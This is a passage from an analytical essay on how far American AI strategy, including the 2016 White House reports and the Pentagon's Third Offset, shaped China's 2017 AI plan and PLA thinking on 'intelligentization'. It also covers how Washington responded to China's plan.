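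Comparing the texts themselves is more useful, particularly if the comparison includes China's "Internet+" plan. Most of the overlap between the White House reports and the 2017 plan was already in the "Internet+" plan, which came out five months before the American reports.

| Subject | China, May 2016 | White House, October 2016 | China, July 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Deep learning and brain-inspired computing | Long-term and basic research | Basic theory and key technologies |
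| Data for training and testing | Public training libraries and standard test sets | Shared datasets and test environments | Shared data libraries and ways to evaluate systems |
| Standards | Common technical, security and privacy standards | Standards and benchmarks | First set of AI standards by 2020 |
| Skilled people | University courses, training bases, recruitment | A study of the AI workforce | AI degrees, institutes and recruitment abroad |
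| Work with companies | Joint research by firms, universities and institutes | Regular reporting by industry to government | Joint innovation by firms, universities and institutes |
| Ethics | Nothing | One of the seven research strategies | Ethical norms in some areas by 2020 |
| Job losses | Nothing | Promise of a separate report | A risk that government must manage |

Research, cooperation with companies and training therefore all have Chinese precedents, which leaves the risks and social disruption of AI as the only item on Allen and Kania's checklist without one. Min and colleagues listed five similarities between the two countries' plans, and all of them except ethics have Chinese precedents too.

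The plan's treatment of ethics and employment is the exception, and it is the best evidence of borrowing. By May 2016 Chinese ministries had written about privacy standards and cybersecurity, but not about ethics or workers whom machines might replace. Fudan's September notice lists only research directions and "new application". By July 2017 the State Council was promising ethical norms and AI laws, and warning about changes in employment, invasions of privacy and damage to social stability. The new subjects entered Chinese planning in the same period that the White House published on them at length. In the brief by Creemers and colleagues, Paul Triolo, an analyst at the Eurasia Group, and Graham Webster, then at Yale Law School, called the plan's attention to regulation and ethics unusually foresighted. Because these passages surprised specialists in Chinese policy, they are more likely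 than the rest of the plan to have come from outside.

The plan's concern with ethics need not have come from the White House, however. A three-year industrial programme has less reason to discuss ethics than a national plan that runs to 2030, so some of the difference is due to the type of document. AI ethics was also widely discussed internationally in 2016. Stanford University published a long study of AI's likely effects in September, and the American research plan cites it. Creemers and colleagues noted that the regulation and ethical use of AI had become a major topic for China's own policy advisers. A Chinese drafter could have taken the concern from any of these sources. Neither Allen and Kania nor Min and colleagues identified a borrowed phrase that would point to the White House in particular.

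By contrast, the origin of the research programme's core can be dated. Fudan's notice named the directions that the expert group meant to pursue, and five of them reappear in the 2017 plan as the areas in which China was to make important progress by 2020.

| Fudan's notice, 1 September 2016 | China's plan, July 2017 | Nearest part of the American research plan |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence of big data | Big data intelligence | A topic within long-term research |
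| Group intelligence | Swarm intelligence | Scalable AI systems, including groups of systems that work together: a topic within long-term research |
| Perception and cross-media reasoning | Cross-medium intelligence | A topic within long-term research |
| Hybrid intelligence | Hybrid enhanced intelligence | Human–AI collaboration |
| "Self-service unmanned system" | Autonomous intelligence systems | More capable and reliable robots: a topic within long-term research |

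The differences in wording seem to come from translation. "Group" and "swarm" intelligence both mean getting results from many people or machines on a network, and "self-service" is evidently a mistake for "autonomous". Cross-media intelligence combines text, images, sound and video. Hybrid intelligence joins people and machines in one system.

Chinese experts had put all five directions on their list before the American research plan appeared. Each direction still has some counterpart in that plan, and hybrid intelligence has a close one, because the second of the seven American strategies is collaboration between people and AI systems. A reader who compared only the published plans might well take the Chinese version for a copy.

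The plan's title comes from the same group of engineers. Pan Yunhe, of Zhejiang University and the Academy of Engineering, proposed the term "AI 2.0" in a 2016 paper. *Special issue on artificial intelligence 2.0*, his introduction to a journal issue on the subject, used "next-generation AI" as another name for it, and "new generation" in the title of the 2017 plan is the same idea. He argued that AI 2.0 was needed because of changes in the world's information systems, such as the spread of the internet and sensors and the arrival of big data. Fudan's notice shows that the Chinese programme came first, which Pan's paper alone would not show because it came out only at the end of December 2016.

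### What Chinese officials said about their reasons

Chinese officials spoke openly about competition but did not name the American reports as their motive. At the July briefing, Li Meng said that Xi Jinping had issued several instructions on AI and had called for China to seize the opportunity and get ahead of others in the field. Li also cited the premier's 2017 work report, which had called for faster development of AI. In March 2017, officials had announced that a national plan was coming.

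Li stressed cooperation when speaking to foreigners. In *Push for AI to strengthen global links*, a report for the state newspaper *China Daily*, Zhang (2017) writes that Li predicted closer contact with foreign institutions, governments and companies, so that China could benefit from their experience. Li also invited Google and Amazon to open research centres in China and help train its engineers. These remarks played down the idea that China had aimed the plan at other countries, and they deserve some scepticism. The plan had called AI a "new focus of international competition", and a vice minister who hoped for American investment would not have repeated that to Google. China could want American companies' laboratories and still want to overtake the United States. If anything, the remark about benefiting from foreign experience fits the view that China was imitating the United States.

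In a 2018 lecture to Chinese legislators, which appears in DigiChina's *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*, the scientist Tan Tieniu listed six countries with national AI strategies before turning to China's plan of 2017. He named the United States first, followed by Japan, Germany, Britain, France and Russia. Presenting China's plan after these six suggests that China was joining a general movement.

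None of these statements shows that an American report changed a Chinese decision. The officials didn't mention the reports, but that is weak evidence for or against American influence. No one has published an internal memorandum from the winter of 2016–17.

### What else could have produced the plan

The most popular alternative explanation for China's plan is AlphaGo's 4–1 victory over Lee Sedol in March 2016. Go is a Chinese game, and many people had seen it as a test of intuition that computers would not pass for years. Kania reported in *China Brief* that the match had been compared to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957 that frightened the United States into spending more on science. PLA strategists also drew lessons from the match.

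The dates fit the AlphaGo explanation better than they fit the White House reports. The academicians' proposal came four months after the match. As a shock to both governments, the match could also help explain why they moved at nearly the same time. The White House announced its work seven weeks after the match, and the American research plan lists the victory at Go among the milestones of recent progress. The "Internet+" plan fits less well because it grew out of a 2015 campaign, so AlphaGo can at most have sped it up.

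Some versions of the story cite the wrong match. Arthur Herman, in an essay on the Hudson Institute's website, wrote that AlphaGo humiliated the Chinese champion Ke Jie, and that the government then mobilised the nation and released its plan less than two months later. But by the time of that match, in May 2017, the Academy's experts had been working on the plan since the previous September, and the text was about six weeks from completion. Ke Jie's defeat may have drawn more attention to the plan, but it cannot have prompted it.

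If AlphaGo was the main cause, the United States was involved through Google, but American government strategy was not. Google owns DeepMind, the London laboratory that built AlphaGo, and Kania describes Beijing as troubled by the superiority of "Western" AI. People who say that China reacted to America often confuse alarm at a company's product with a response to a government's strategy. The difference matters in practice, because AlphaGo would still have won if the White House had published nothing in 2016.

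Rogier Creemers argued that the plan is best understood as a product of China's own planning tradition. He compared Chinese policymaking to a pyramid of champagne glasses. The top glass holds what the Communist Party regards as the main problem of the age, which in 2017 was the gap between people's material needs and the country's productivity. This problem spills over into smaller ones below, and officials write plans to solve them. Since Deng Xiaoping's time, science and technology have been a standard answer. On this view, AI follows from earlier drives to put government and business online, and its main uses are at home, in making health care cheaper for an ageing population, improving transport in the big cities and supervising civil servants more closely.

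Creemers was right that foreign readers tend to see themselves in Chinese documents, and the plan does discuss health care and transport at some length. His account explains the plan's timing less well. China already had an ageing population and low productivity in 2014, but it had no national AI plan then. His account also fits poorly with the plan's opening section, which puts international competition before the economy and social needs. The planning tradition made it likely that Beijing would write an AI plan at some point, and it supplied the format of output targets with deadlines, but something else must explain the urgency.

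In the same brief, Triolo and Webster described the Ministry of Science and Technology as a declining power in Beijing and the plan as its attempt to stay relevant. Private companies were doing the most important work in AI, and rival bodies, such as the one overseeing the internet regulator, had their own claims on digital policy. The plan linked AI to nearly every other notable science programme and placed a new office inside the ministry to carry out the plan.

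The drafting record supports Triolo and Webster quite well, though they did not cite most of it. The "Internet+" plan had left coordination to a conference of several ministries. A few months later the science ministry was commissioning a strategy from the Academy of Engineering, and by July 2017 it had the office. This explains why the ministry wanted a plan with the State Council's name on it. It does not fully explain why the leadership agreed, though the passage about developed countries would have helped the ministry's case.

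These explanations are more compatible than they seem when presented separately. AlphaGo made AI urgent, the planning system turned that urgency into a plan, and the ministry had a reason to make the plan large. Together, these factors can explain the plan without American strategy, though American strategy could have strengthened any of them.

### Existence, timing, rank and content

The claim that American strategy caused China to make a plan is very weak. The October reports came too late. The White House announcement of May 2016 came early enough, but it contained too little, and China had other reasons to act. Kania's remark about the "impetus" for China's strategy therefore went too far if she meant the published reports. Without those reports, China would almost certainly have produced a national AI plan in 2017 or soon afterwards.

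No one has found a change in the plan's schedule. The text was finished ten months after the expert committee first met, which is fast for a document with so many contributors, but the work had begun at that pace before the White House published anything. In May 2016 the ministries had aimed to draw level with the rest of the world by 2018, but the State Council later moved this near-term target back to 2020. American pressure was also easing while the Chinese were writing. Metz reported complaints from AI experts that the Trump White House had done little to follow up its predecessor's reports. Beijing may have hurried to take advantage of this, but it would then have been responding to American neglect rather than American strategy.

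The American influence on the plan's rank is harder to judge. China's AI policy rose from a joint plan of several ministries in May 2016 to a State Council plan under a vice premier's direction in July 2017. Li Meng's account and the Fudan notice indicate that the top leadership had backed the project by the end of August 2016, so the October reports did not create that support. They may have helped to keep it, or to widen a research strategy into a plan for the whole economy. The passage about developed countries looks like part of an argument for high rank. Foreign plans, probably the American ones most of all, plausibly made that argument easier to win, but nobody has shown that it would have failed without them.

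The plan's goal of leadership by 2030 and its five main research directions were Chinese in origin and predated the White House reports, as did most of the general policies on the American critics' lists. The sections on ethics, law and employment are the most likely to have drawn on the reports. Some influence there is more plausible than not, although the same ideas could have come from other sources. The Academy's working drafts from the autumn of 2016 would probably settle the question. If a September draft already had a chapter on ethics and jobs, there would be little case for borrowing. If the chapter first appeared in November, Allen and Kania's joke about copies on the drafters' desks would seem much closer to the truth.

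## American military plans and Chinese military thinking on AI

If an American plan drew the PLA into military AI, it was most likely the Third Offset, the Pentagon's effort to regain its military lead through AI and autonomy. Robert Work, the Pentagon's second-ranking official from 2014 to 2017, led it. Chinese military writers had been discussing the programme for almost two years when the White House reports of 2016 came out. Those reports were mainly about civilian research and were less threatening.

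### What the Third Offset proposed

A military offsets an opponent's strength by countering it with something different, usually better technology, instead of matching it in numbers. Work counted two earlier American offsets, both aimed at the Soviet Union. In the 1950s the United States deployed battlefield nuclear weapons to make up for the larger Soviet army in Europe. From the 1970s it developed precision-guided weapons, stealth aircraft, and sensors and networks to direct them. In *A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018*, Gentile, Shurkin and colleagues (2021) trace Work's use of the idea to an online lecture by Paul Kaminski, a veteran of the stealth programme. They add that nobody knows whether the first two offsets would have stopped a Soviet invasion, because none came.

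When Chuck Hagel announced the effort in November 2014, he said little about AI. The fields he listed, according to AIP's *Defense Secretary Hagel Launches Defense Innovative Initiative* (2014), a bulletin from the American Institute of Physics, were robotics, autonomous systems, miniaturization, big data and advanced manufacturing. AI moved to the centre over the following year. In a speech of December 2015, Work (2015), in *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work*, named five "building blocks":

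- Learning machines would search large amounts of data for signs of an attack, and would respond where people are too slow, as in cyber defence.
- Human–machine collaboration meant computers that help people decide. Work's example was the F-35 pilot's helmet, which gathers information from all around the aircraft into one display.
- Assisted human operations meant wearable electronics and perhaps powered suits for soldiers.
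- Human–machine combat teaming would pair crewed aircraft and ships with drones.
- Semi-autonomous weapons would share data over a network and keep working under jamming and cyberattack.

Work wanted people to keep the decision to use lethal force, except in defence against fast attacks. He expected the 2017 budget to include $12–15 billion for war games, experiments and demonstrations. In *Beyond the Third Offset*, Hasik (2018) thought the programme was still mostly a technology strategy, despite official denials, and doubted that the United States had a lasting advantage in autonomy or AI. Work didn't expect one either. He said everybody would be able to get AI because companies were driving its progress.

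The name "Third Offset Strategy" soon fell out of use. According to the Congressional Research Service's *What Next for the Third Offset Strategy?*, James Mattis, who became defense secretary in January 2017, did not use it. But many of Work's ideas survived in the 2018 National Defense Strategy, and Gentile and colleagues regard their survival as the best proof of his influence.

### Why the Pentagon wanted it

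The Pentagon's immediate worry was Chinese and Russian missiles. For about 25 years after the Cold War, American ships and aircraft could get close to almost any opponent without much danger. By 2014 China and Russia had long-range guided missiles, along with the sensors and networks to aim them, and could hit American forces both on their way to a war and after they arrived. The Pentagon called this problem anti-access/area denial. Work said both countries were spending heavily to reach rough parity with the United States in guided weapons.

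Most of his battlefield examples were Russian. In eastern Ukraine, he said, artillery hit Ukrainian commanders within minutes of their using a radio, and jamming brought down their drones. He spoke more briefly about AI, saying without details that China was "investing heavily in robotics and autonomy" and quoting the Russian chief of staff on the prospect of a fully robotic unit. So the Pentagon was presenting military AI as an answer to Chinese work as early as 2015.

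Hagel also had domestic reasons. Nextgov's *Hagel outlines DOD 'innovation initiative'* (2014) lists tight budgets and the Pentagon's need for private-sector expertise alongside the rise of China and Russia. The emphasis on China grew over time. According to Gentile and colleagues, Work and others complained that the Obama White House would not let them describe China as a potential adversary. In 2019, after leaving office, Work and his former aide Greg Grant described the Third Offset as a way to disrupt China's own offset strategy. The Diplomat's *Is China Pulling Off Its Own 'Offset' Strategy?* (2019) calls this a recharacterization, which seems fair. Gentile and colleagues relied heavily on interviews with the people who ran the programme and did not examine whether American intelligence agencies shared their view of Chinese and Russian progress, so their history is good evidence of what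 Work and his allies believed but much weaker evidence that those beliefs were correct.

The PLA's plan to complete its shift to information technology by 2020 was a response to the precision warfare the United States displayed in the 1991 Gulf War, according to Wood (2016) in *Chinese Perceptions of the "Third Offset Strategy"*. Elsa Kania wrote in The Strategy Bridge's *From the Third U.S. Offset to China's First Offset* that the PLA had used second-offset technologies to build the missile forces that now worried Washington.

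Work also wanted foreign officers to pay attention. He said the Pentagon would "reveal to deter and conceal for warfighting advantage", and he hoped that competitors would wonder what it was hiding. He did not mind if they followed, as long as the United States stayed ahead. The large Chinese literature on the Third Offset is therefore partly what Work intended.

### A study of 140 Chinese articles

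*The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* (*International Affairs*, 2025), by Jinghan Zeng, a scholar of Chinese politics, is the fullest attempt to measure that literature. Zeng searched China's largest academic database for articles with both "intelligent" (智能) and "military" (军事) in the title, and found 140 from 1988 to 2022, totalling more than 800,000 characters. Their writers were mostly officers, defence engineers, policy analysts and academics, many of them at military institutes and defence companies. Zeng reviewed each article and used text-analysis software to count words.

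The first article, by Qian Xiaojiang in 1988, was about software to support military decisions. Qian noted how fast the United States was developing such software and urged China to "have some sense of urgency". Interest stayed minimal until 2015, when it began to grow quickly.

Ninety of the articles, or 64%, mention the United States. It comes up more often than all other countries combined, including Russia, Japan, Britain and Israel. It appears in phrases such as "US military" and "American AI", but also in "the US publishes" and "the US proposes", so the articles discuss American documents and ideas as well as American weapons.

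Anxiety was one of the two main attitudes Zeng found in the articles. In 2017 Wang Li, of the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group, wrote that the United States had released the Third Offset to widen its lead, and that China "urgently needs to catch up". Hu Xiaofeng, of the PLA's National Defence University, feared that a military that fell behind in AI might never recover, because a war might not leave it enough time. He thought this made AI different from earlier waves of modernisation, in which the PLA could catch up gradually.

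Chinese military authors also wanted to learn from the United States. A 2020 article by Ji and Zhang reviewed American plans and operational concepts, including dispersed operations, drone swarms and autonomous aerial refuelling. Many authors wanted the PLA to follow foreign programmes closely and draw lessons from them. Zeng noticed that they wrote more about catching up with the United States than about overtaking it.

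Few Chinese writers on military AI urged caution, and almost all the rest wanted faster action. Two who did urge caution, Li Hao and Du Yanbo, warned in 2022 that reforms based on a vague idea of AI and a vivid imagination could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder" to the PLA.

### What the study can support

Zeng concludes from these articles that American success in AI became a primary source of Chinese anxiety and accelerated Chinese AI plans. The articles are fairly good evidence of anxiety, at least among the people who wrote them, but they do not show that American plans accelerated Chinese ones.

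The sample is narrow. It would exclude an article called "Intelligentized Warfare" (智能化战争), because the title lacks the word for "military", and most articles about the Third Offset. Authors before 2015 may also have used other terms for similar technology, which would make early interest look smaller than it was.

The writers often stood to gain from raising alarm. Wang Li's employer builds drone swarms and command systems, and would profit if China decided it urgently needed more of them. Zeng concedes that people who write about military AI tend to believe in it, and that the articles do not represent the PLA's official position.

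The word counts also need to be compared with counts from Chinese articles on other military subjects, to show whether articles on AI mention the United States more. The United States has the world's most powerful armed forces and publishes a great deal about them, so Chinese articles about submarines or logistics would probably also mention it more than any other country. The PLA has fought little in recent decades, and Kania's essay for the Hoover Institution describes its long habit of studying American wars to make up for this.

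The growth after 2015 has the same problem. It began soon after Hagel's speech and before AlphaGo's victory in March 2016, which fits the Third Offset. But no year has more than about 25 articles, so the first increase is only a handful of papers. AI was also becoming a popular subject everywhere. To test whether the growth was specific to military writing, one could count Chinese articles with "intelligent" and "education" or "medicine" in the title. If those multiplied just as fast from 2015, the Third Offset would explain little of the growth.

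Zeng draws on more than the 140 articles for his strongest claim, that China "swiftly emulated" the White House reports in its 2017 plan. He cites Allen and Kania's *Foreign Policy* article for the similarity between the documents, so his study does not independently support theirs. He also cites defence writers on the importance of the White House reports, but these writers published their work in 2017 and 2018, after Chinese experts had begun work on the plan.

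Zeng's study also misdates AlphaGo's victory over Ke Jie, placing it in early 2016 with the victory over Lee Sedol. Ke Jie lost in May 2017, too late to explain the growth of interest in 2015 and 2016.

### How PLA writers read the Third Offset

Chinese discussion of the programme began almost at once. In December 2014 a military magazine asked whether it was a hope or a fantasy. In 2015 Ye Jianjun, a professor at a PLA academy, called it "Cold War thinking". Three researchers at a state missile company thought the programme centred on precision weapons and electronic warfare, and that the Americans wanted smarter systems mainly because an enemy might jam them. Wood, who collected these examples, saw Chinese policymakers reacting to the programme, but noted that China was still acquiring the technology of the second offset and often preferred to undercut American strengths rather than copy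 them.

Fan Gaoyue, a retired senior colonel who had worked at the PLA's Academy of Military Science, gave a more systematic account in *A Chinese Perspective on the US Third Offset Strategy* (2017). Fan reported that Chinese publications had carried hundreds of papers on the strategy. Some described it as a trap to draw China and Russia into an arms race on American terms, some as a hoax to hide American weakness, and others as a genuine attempt to keep a technological lead. Fan leaned towards the last view and attributed the strategy to American anxiety about relative decline.

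Fan doubted that China would respond with a similar strategy. He wrote that the Soviet Union had damaged its economy by competing with the second offset, and that Beijing had learned from this. He expected China to develop the technologies it most needed by its own methods and to set its defence budget according to threats and economic growth. As a retired officer writing for an American university, Fan had a reason to make this forecast sound reassuring. Still, the argument that the Third Offset was a trap gave Chinese officers a reason not to imitate it, which is easy to miss given Zeng's emphasis on emulation.

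Fan never used the words "artificial intelligence". He listed the strategy's main technologies as space, undersea warfare, aircraft, missile defence and new weapons, including lasers and "smart weapons". Even an attentive Chinese reader in early 2017 could take the Third Offset for a general rearmament programme. If others read it the same way, the number of papers overstates its influence on Chinese thinking about AI in particular.

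The vocabulary is better evidence of borrowing. In *Battlefield Singularity*, Kania (2017) found that PLA researchers had followed the Third Offset closely and adopted the American distinction between a human "in the loop", who approves each action, and one "on the loop", who supervises and can step in. The distinction also appeared in a Chinese patent for controlling several drones at once. Chinese writers discussed human–machine "coordination", "fusion" and "hybrid" intelligence too, apparently adapting these ideas from American writings without always defining them, as one would expect of people taking up a foreign debate quickly.

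Some of the American ideas were older than the Third Offset. PLA authors wrote repeatedly about Deep Green, a 2000s project at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It was meant to predict how a battle might develop and offer a commander several courses of action. Hu Xiaofeng named both Deep Green and AlphaGo as inspirations. Chinese officers were evidently studying American military research whether or not it was part of a current strategy.

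Kania expected Chinese ideas to diverge from American ones over time. PLA commanders tend to keep decisions at the top and distrust their subordinates, so they might welcome machines that let them bypass junior officers. She had also found little Chinese discussion of the legal and ethical limits that concerned the Pentagon. But she pointed out that commanders who dislike delegating to people might be just as reluctant to delegate to software. Work was more confident, predicting that authoritarian governments would choose full automation because they regard people as the weak link, as Soviet planners had. The early evidence did not support him. Liu Guozhi, the general in charge of the PLA's science and technology commission, called a combination of human and machine intelligence the highest form of future intelligence, which is close to Work's view.

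### The PLA and AlphaGo

The PLA responded quickly to AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol. The journal *China Military Science* published a summary of a workshop on the match and military decision-making in its 2 April 2016 issue, less than three weeks after the last game. Kania found several other high-level meetings on the subject. That August, the Joint Staff Department, which helps the Central Military Commission direct operations, wrote that the match had shown AI's "tremendous potential" for command, war-gaming and decision support. The most cited and most downloaded article in Zeng's sample is an analysis of how AlphaGo worked and what it could mean for the armed forces.

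Officers were used to AI that recognised images or steered drones. A Go program that planned many moves ahead and beat a master seemed closer to a general's work, and one Chinese commentary compared the board to a battlefield and the player to a commander. The comparison overstates the program's ability, because a commander, unlike a Go player, does not see every piece. But it helps to explain why the PLA was, in Kania's judgement, especially interested in using AI to support command.

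The Joint Staff Department's commentary is the best evidence of the AlphaGo match's importance, because it came from a central military organ rather than from individual scholars. But the discussion had begun before the match. In December 2015, Chinese media reported on AI for command systems at the National University of Defense Technology. In January 2016, the PLA's newspaper carried an article by Pang Hongliang on the dawn of an "intelligentized" military revolution. In *China's Quest for an AI Revolution in Warfare* (2017), an article for The Strategy Bridge, Kania cites Pang's article as an example of Third Offset influence. AlphaGo seems to have spread a specialist interest to senior officers.

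### How intelligentization became official policy

The word "intelligentization" entered official military language gradually. In 2015 Major General Wang Kebin, who directed informatization for the PLA's General Staff, used a sequence from digital technology to networks to intelligentization, which the 2017 plan later applied to the economy. The 2015 defence white paper also listed "smart" weapons among the trends in world military affairs, and "smart" is a common translation of the same Chinese word.

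Both texts came out after Hagel's speech, so American influence is possible. However, Wang's sequence follows from the PLA's own programme. A military that has spent years collecting data through sensors and networks will want machines to sort it, whatever its rivals announce.

Xi Jinping gave the decisive endorsement in October 2017, when he told the 19th Party Congress to "accelerate the development of military intelligentization". Because the PLA answers to the Party, this carried more weight with it than the State Council's plan of that July. The defence white paper of July 2019 noted a growing role for intelligence in warfare, and the five-year plan for 2021–2025 called for mechanization, informatization and intelligentization to develop together. By then, according to CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, intelligentization had become the guiding idea of PLA modernisation.

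The PLA has not published an official explanation of how it would fight an intelligentized war, and CSET considers the vagueness deliberate. This makes comparison with American doctrine difficult. In 2017, Kania suggested that the branches of the PLA might use the term to compete for money. The vagueness leaves room for this, since a branch that wants new drones could call them intelligentized.

Xi spoke three months after Work left the Pentagon, when Mattis had stopped using the name "Third Offset". Beijing gave intelligentization a higher priority even though the Americans seemed to have lost interest in that programme. This suggests that by late 2017 the policy had enough Chinese support to continue without Work's speeches. The evidence is weak, however, because the Pentagon kept investing in AI and Chinese officers could see that it did.

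### Research before 2014

Chinese work on military AI began long before the Third Offset. Kania traces some of it to the 863 Plan, a state programme for advanced technology that supported early AI research from the late 1980s. Two later state programmes also funded AI. In February 2014, nine months before Hagel's speech, the voice-technology company iFlytek received a licence to supply the PLA, and it later worked with the military on speech recognition and generation.

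On this record, the Third Offset was not the origin of Chinese military AI, but American influence is still possible, since Qian was already pointing to the United States in 1988. Chinese engineers were measuring themselves against American research long before Washington had an AI strategy. Until about 2015, though, AI was one technical specialty among many, and few officers expected it to change warfare as a whole.

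### Chinese writing since 2022

Zeng's sample ends in 2022, about when ChatGPT appeared. *ChatGPT as a security threat* (Zeng 2025) found that the chatbot's success revived Chinese fears of losing ground and raised a new one, that such systems could threaten the Party's ideology and hold on power. China responded partly with domestic regulation. Like AlphaGo, ChatGPT was an American company's product and not part of a government plan.

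Some Chinese scholars now argue quite openly that China should respond to American military AI. *The Impact of the U.S. AI Militarization on China-U.S. Strategic Stability*, an article from Fudan University, recommends that China strengthen its intelligent-warfare capabilities to defend itself while also promoting international rules. Qi (2026), who teaches at Peking University, takes a milder position in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications*, writing that Washington wants to deploy military AI faster to preserve its advantages and that Beijing attaches similar importance to AI for its own defence.

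Yuan (2026) reviews Chinese debates about the benefits and dangers of military AI, including its use in nuclear command. Concern about the dangers was rare in Zeng's older sample. Chinese experts may have become more cautious, or Yuan may have drawn on more cautious writers, since nuclear specialists have stronger reasons to worry about unreliable software. The views Yuan reviews are mostly academic, and they are weaker evidence of what serving officers think of current American programmes than the PLA articles of 2015–2017 were of what officers thought of the Third Offset.

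### Ideas and weapons

American influence is harder to find in Chinese weapons, such as drone swarms, than in Chinese writing. Both countries have developed swarms, and Chinese authors discussed the American projects. China Electronics Technology Group flew swarms of 67, 119 and then 200 drones, the last in May 2018. But an exhibit in China's Military Museum, which Kania describes in her Hoover Institution essay, depicts a swarm attacking an aircraft carrier, which may be what the PLA wants swarms for. The PLA has looked for ways to threaten American carriers since long before the Pentagon had plans for AI. A Chinese swarm of this kind is a response to the American navy, and China would have had a reason to build it even without Work's speeches.

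Electronic warfare is the closest case to a direct Chinese response to American plans. Robert Work described DARPA projects to build jammers that could learn to counter an unfamiliar signal during a mission. Kania writes that the PLA's interest in similar systems came partly from concern about American efforts. But she describes only research, and neither she nor Zeng identifies a weapon that the PLA would not have developed without the Third Offset.

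Purchasing records may eventually provide better evidence. CSET's *China's AI Arsenal* (2026) examines thousands of requests that the PLA issued to suppliers in 2023 and 2024. The case for imitation would be much stronger if requests for a particular system regularly followed its appearance in American plans, and did not follow its appearance in commercial products. These records cannot show this for the Third Offset, because they date from a decade after Hagel's speech.

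American strategy substantially influenced Chinese military thought. PLA writers took terms, examples and an argument for urgency from the Third Offset, and were using all of these before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol. The Third Offset probably made the Chinese discussion happen earlier, but it is impossible to say whether by months or years. Kania goes further, writing in her Hoover essay that China's reaction to the Third Offset shaped the priority the PLA gave to military innovation. That is plausible, but informatization, AlphaGo and the growth of China's own AI companies also encouraged the PLA to prioritize innovation. Without the Third Offset, the PLA would very likely still have adopted intelligentization, perhaps somewhat later and with fewer American phrases.

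## How Washington responded to China's plan, and how China responded to export controls

### American reactions to the 2017 plan

American journalists and technology experts reacted to China's 2017 plan within days, long before their government did. Axios ran the headline "China declares AI war with U.S.", although the article was mostly about research spending and Chinese investment in American start-ups. Axios had no full figures for Chinese spending but expected it to be far higher than America's. Adelyn Zhou of Topbots told Axios that some American government departments were worried about the Chinese investment. She thought worrying would not help if Washington cut its own financial support.

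By February 2018 the complaints were mainly about the White House. Tim Hwang, who had worked on AI policy at Google, told Metz that experts were still waiting for the White House to "provide some direction". Michael Kratsios, the deputy chief technology officer who was then running its science office, said the concerns were unfounded.

Some of the alarm came from treating China's targets as forecasts. In November 2017 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, told a security conference that China would catch up by 2020, be better than the United States by 2025 and dominate the AI industry by 2030. These are the three dates in the State Council's plan. Schmidt's view soon gained official influence because he chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in August 2018.

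Many of the American researchers who talked about China's plan also wanted money from Washington, and many of the technology companies wanted less regulation. Schmidt's speech is the first entry in the AI Now Institute's *Tracking the US and China AI Arms Race*, a timeline of American race rhetoric. In later entries, Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook uses Chinese competition as an argument against privacy rules, and Schmidt and others use it against antitrust law. These entries show how useful China had become in arguments about other issues. They cannot show how much the plan itself changed American opinion, because AI Now chose them to support a case against the large technology companies.

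### What the White House wrote about China

The Trump administration published its National Security Strategy on 18 December 2017, five months after the Chinese plan. The White House (2017) listed AI among eight technologies that the United States would prioritize, and added that AI in particular was "progressing rapidly". The list does not mention China. Elsewhere in the strategy, the White House accused "competitors such as China" of stealing American intellectual property worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year, but this accusation was about technology in general.

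The White House did connect China with AI in a later passage, on propaganda and information, but as a complaint about Chinese domestic politics. It wrote that China used data and AI "to rate the loyalty of its citizens to the state", and that these ratings affected people's jobs. None of these passages mentions the 2017 plan or its goal of leadership by 2030.

Elsa Kania compared China's AI plan with the US National Security Strategy in China Brief and suggested only that Washington was "perhaps" recognising a new era. Her caution seems right, because the administration had many other disputes with Beijing. *President Donald J. Trump Announces a National Security Strategy*, a White House summary published by the American Institute in Taiwan, describes China and Russia as "revisionist powers" that use technology, propaganda and coercion. The strategy would almost certainly have treated China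 as a rival even if Beijing had never published an AI plan. The plan may have helped make AI a priority, but the defence news outlet C4ISRNET (2018) reported in January that it was still unclear how the administration meant to advance the technology.

A fuller American policy came on 11 February 2019, when Trump signed an executive order launching the American AI Initiative. The Trump administration's *Executive Order 13859* (2019) names neither China nor its plan, and comes closest with the phrase "strategic competitors and adversarial nations". Few readers can have missed the meaning, since the National Security Strategy had already called China a strategic competitor. The order also has little of the alarm that experts had been expressing. Its premise is that the United States is "the world leader" in AI research and deployment and must stay there.

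Trump ordered agencies to give AI priority in their research budgets, share more federal data and computing power with researchers, help develop technical standards and favour AI in existing fellowship programmes. He provided no new money and set no output targets. Most of these instructions follow the White House reports of 2016, and the order draws much more on Obama's research plan than on anything the State Council wrote.

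The main addition was a plan to protect the American advantage in AI against competitors and adversaries. Trump gave officials 120 days to prepare it and allowed them to classify it. The 2016 recommendations included nothing similar. Fear of China probably explains the addition, but that fear was largely about theft and Chinese investment, and would have existed without China's 2017 plan.

There is little evidence that China's plan prompted the American order. The order came nineteen months after the plan, and by 2019 a government without an AI strategy was beginning to look unusual. The plan clearly helped Americans who wanted a national strategy make their case, and it may have brought the order forward. But no drafter has said so publicly, and nothing in the order appears to be borrowed from the Chinese plan.

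### Whether Washington read the plan correctly

Many Americans saw the 2017 plan as a national master plan, in which the leadership sets a goal and ministries, provinces and companies carry it out. In January 2019 Frederick Kempe, head of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, wrote that Western executives had heard that Xi Jinping had declared "a sort of space race or Manhattan Project around AI".

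Paul Triolo and Jimmy Goodrich, analysts of Chinese technology policy, had already given a different account in New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018). They argued that the Chinese government was "riding a wave" of private investment that had begun well before the plan. In November 2017, for instance, the science ministry named four companies to a "national team" for AI. Alibaba was to work on managing cities, Baidu on self-driving cars, Tencent on medical imaging and iFlytek on speech recognition. All four were already doing this work, and Triolo and Goodrich thought officials wanted to take credit for it.

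The ministries did not fully coordinate their work either. The science ministry shared its implementation office with 15 other agencies. The ministry controlled most central research funding, but the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, had broad freedom to hand out subsidies and helped set up its own alliance of more than 200 companies. The ministries' calls for projects overlapped. Most of the companies the planning agency supported seemed to have plenty of private capital, and Alibaba would almost certainly have built its city-management system without a subsidy.

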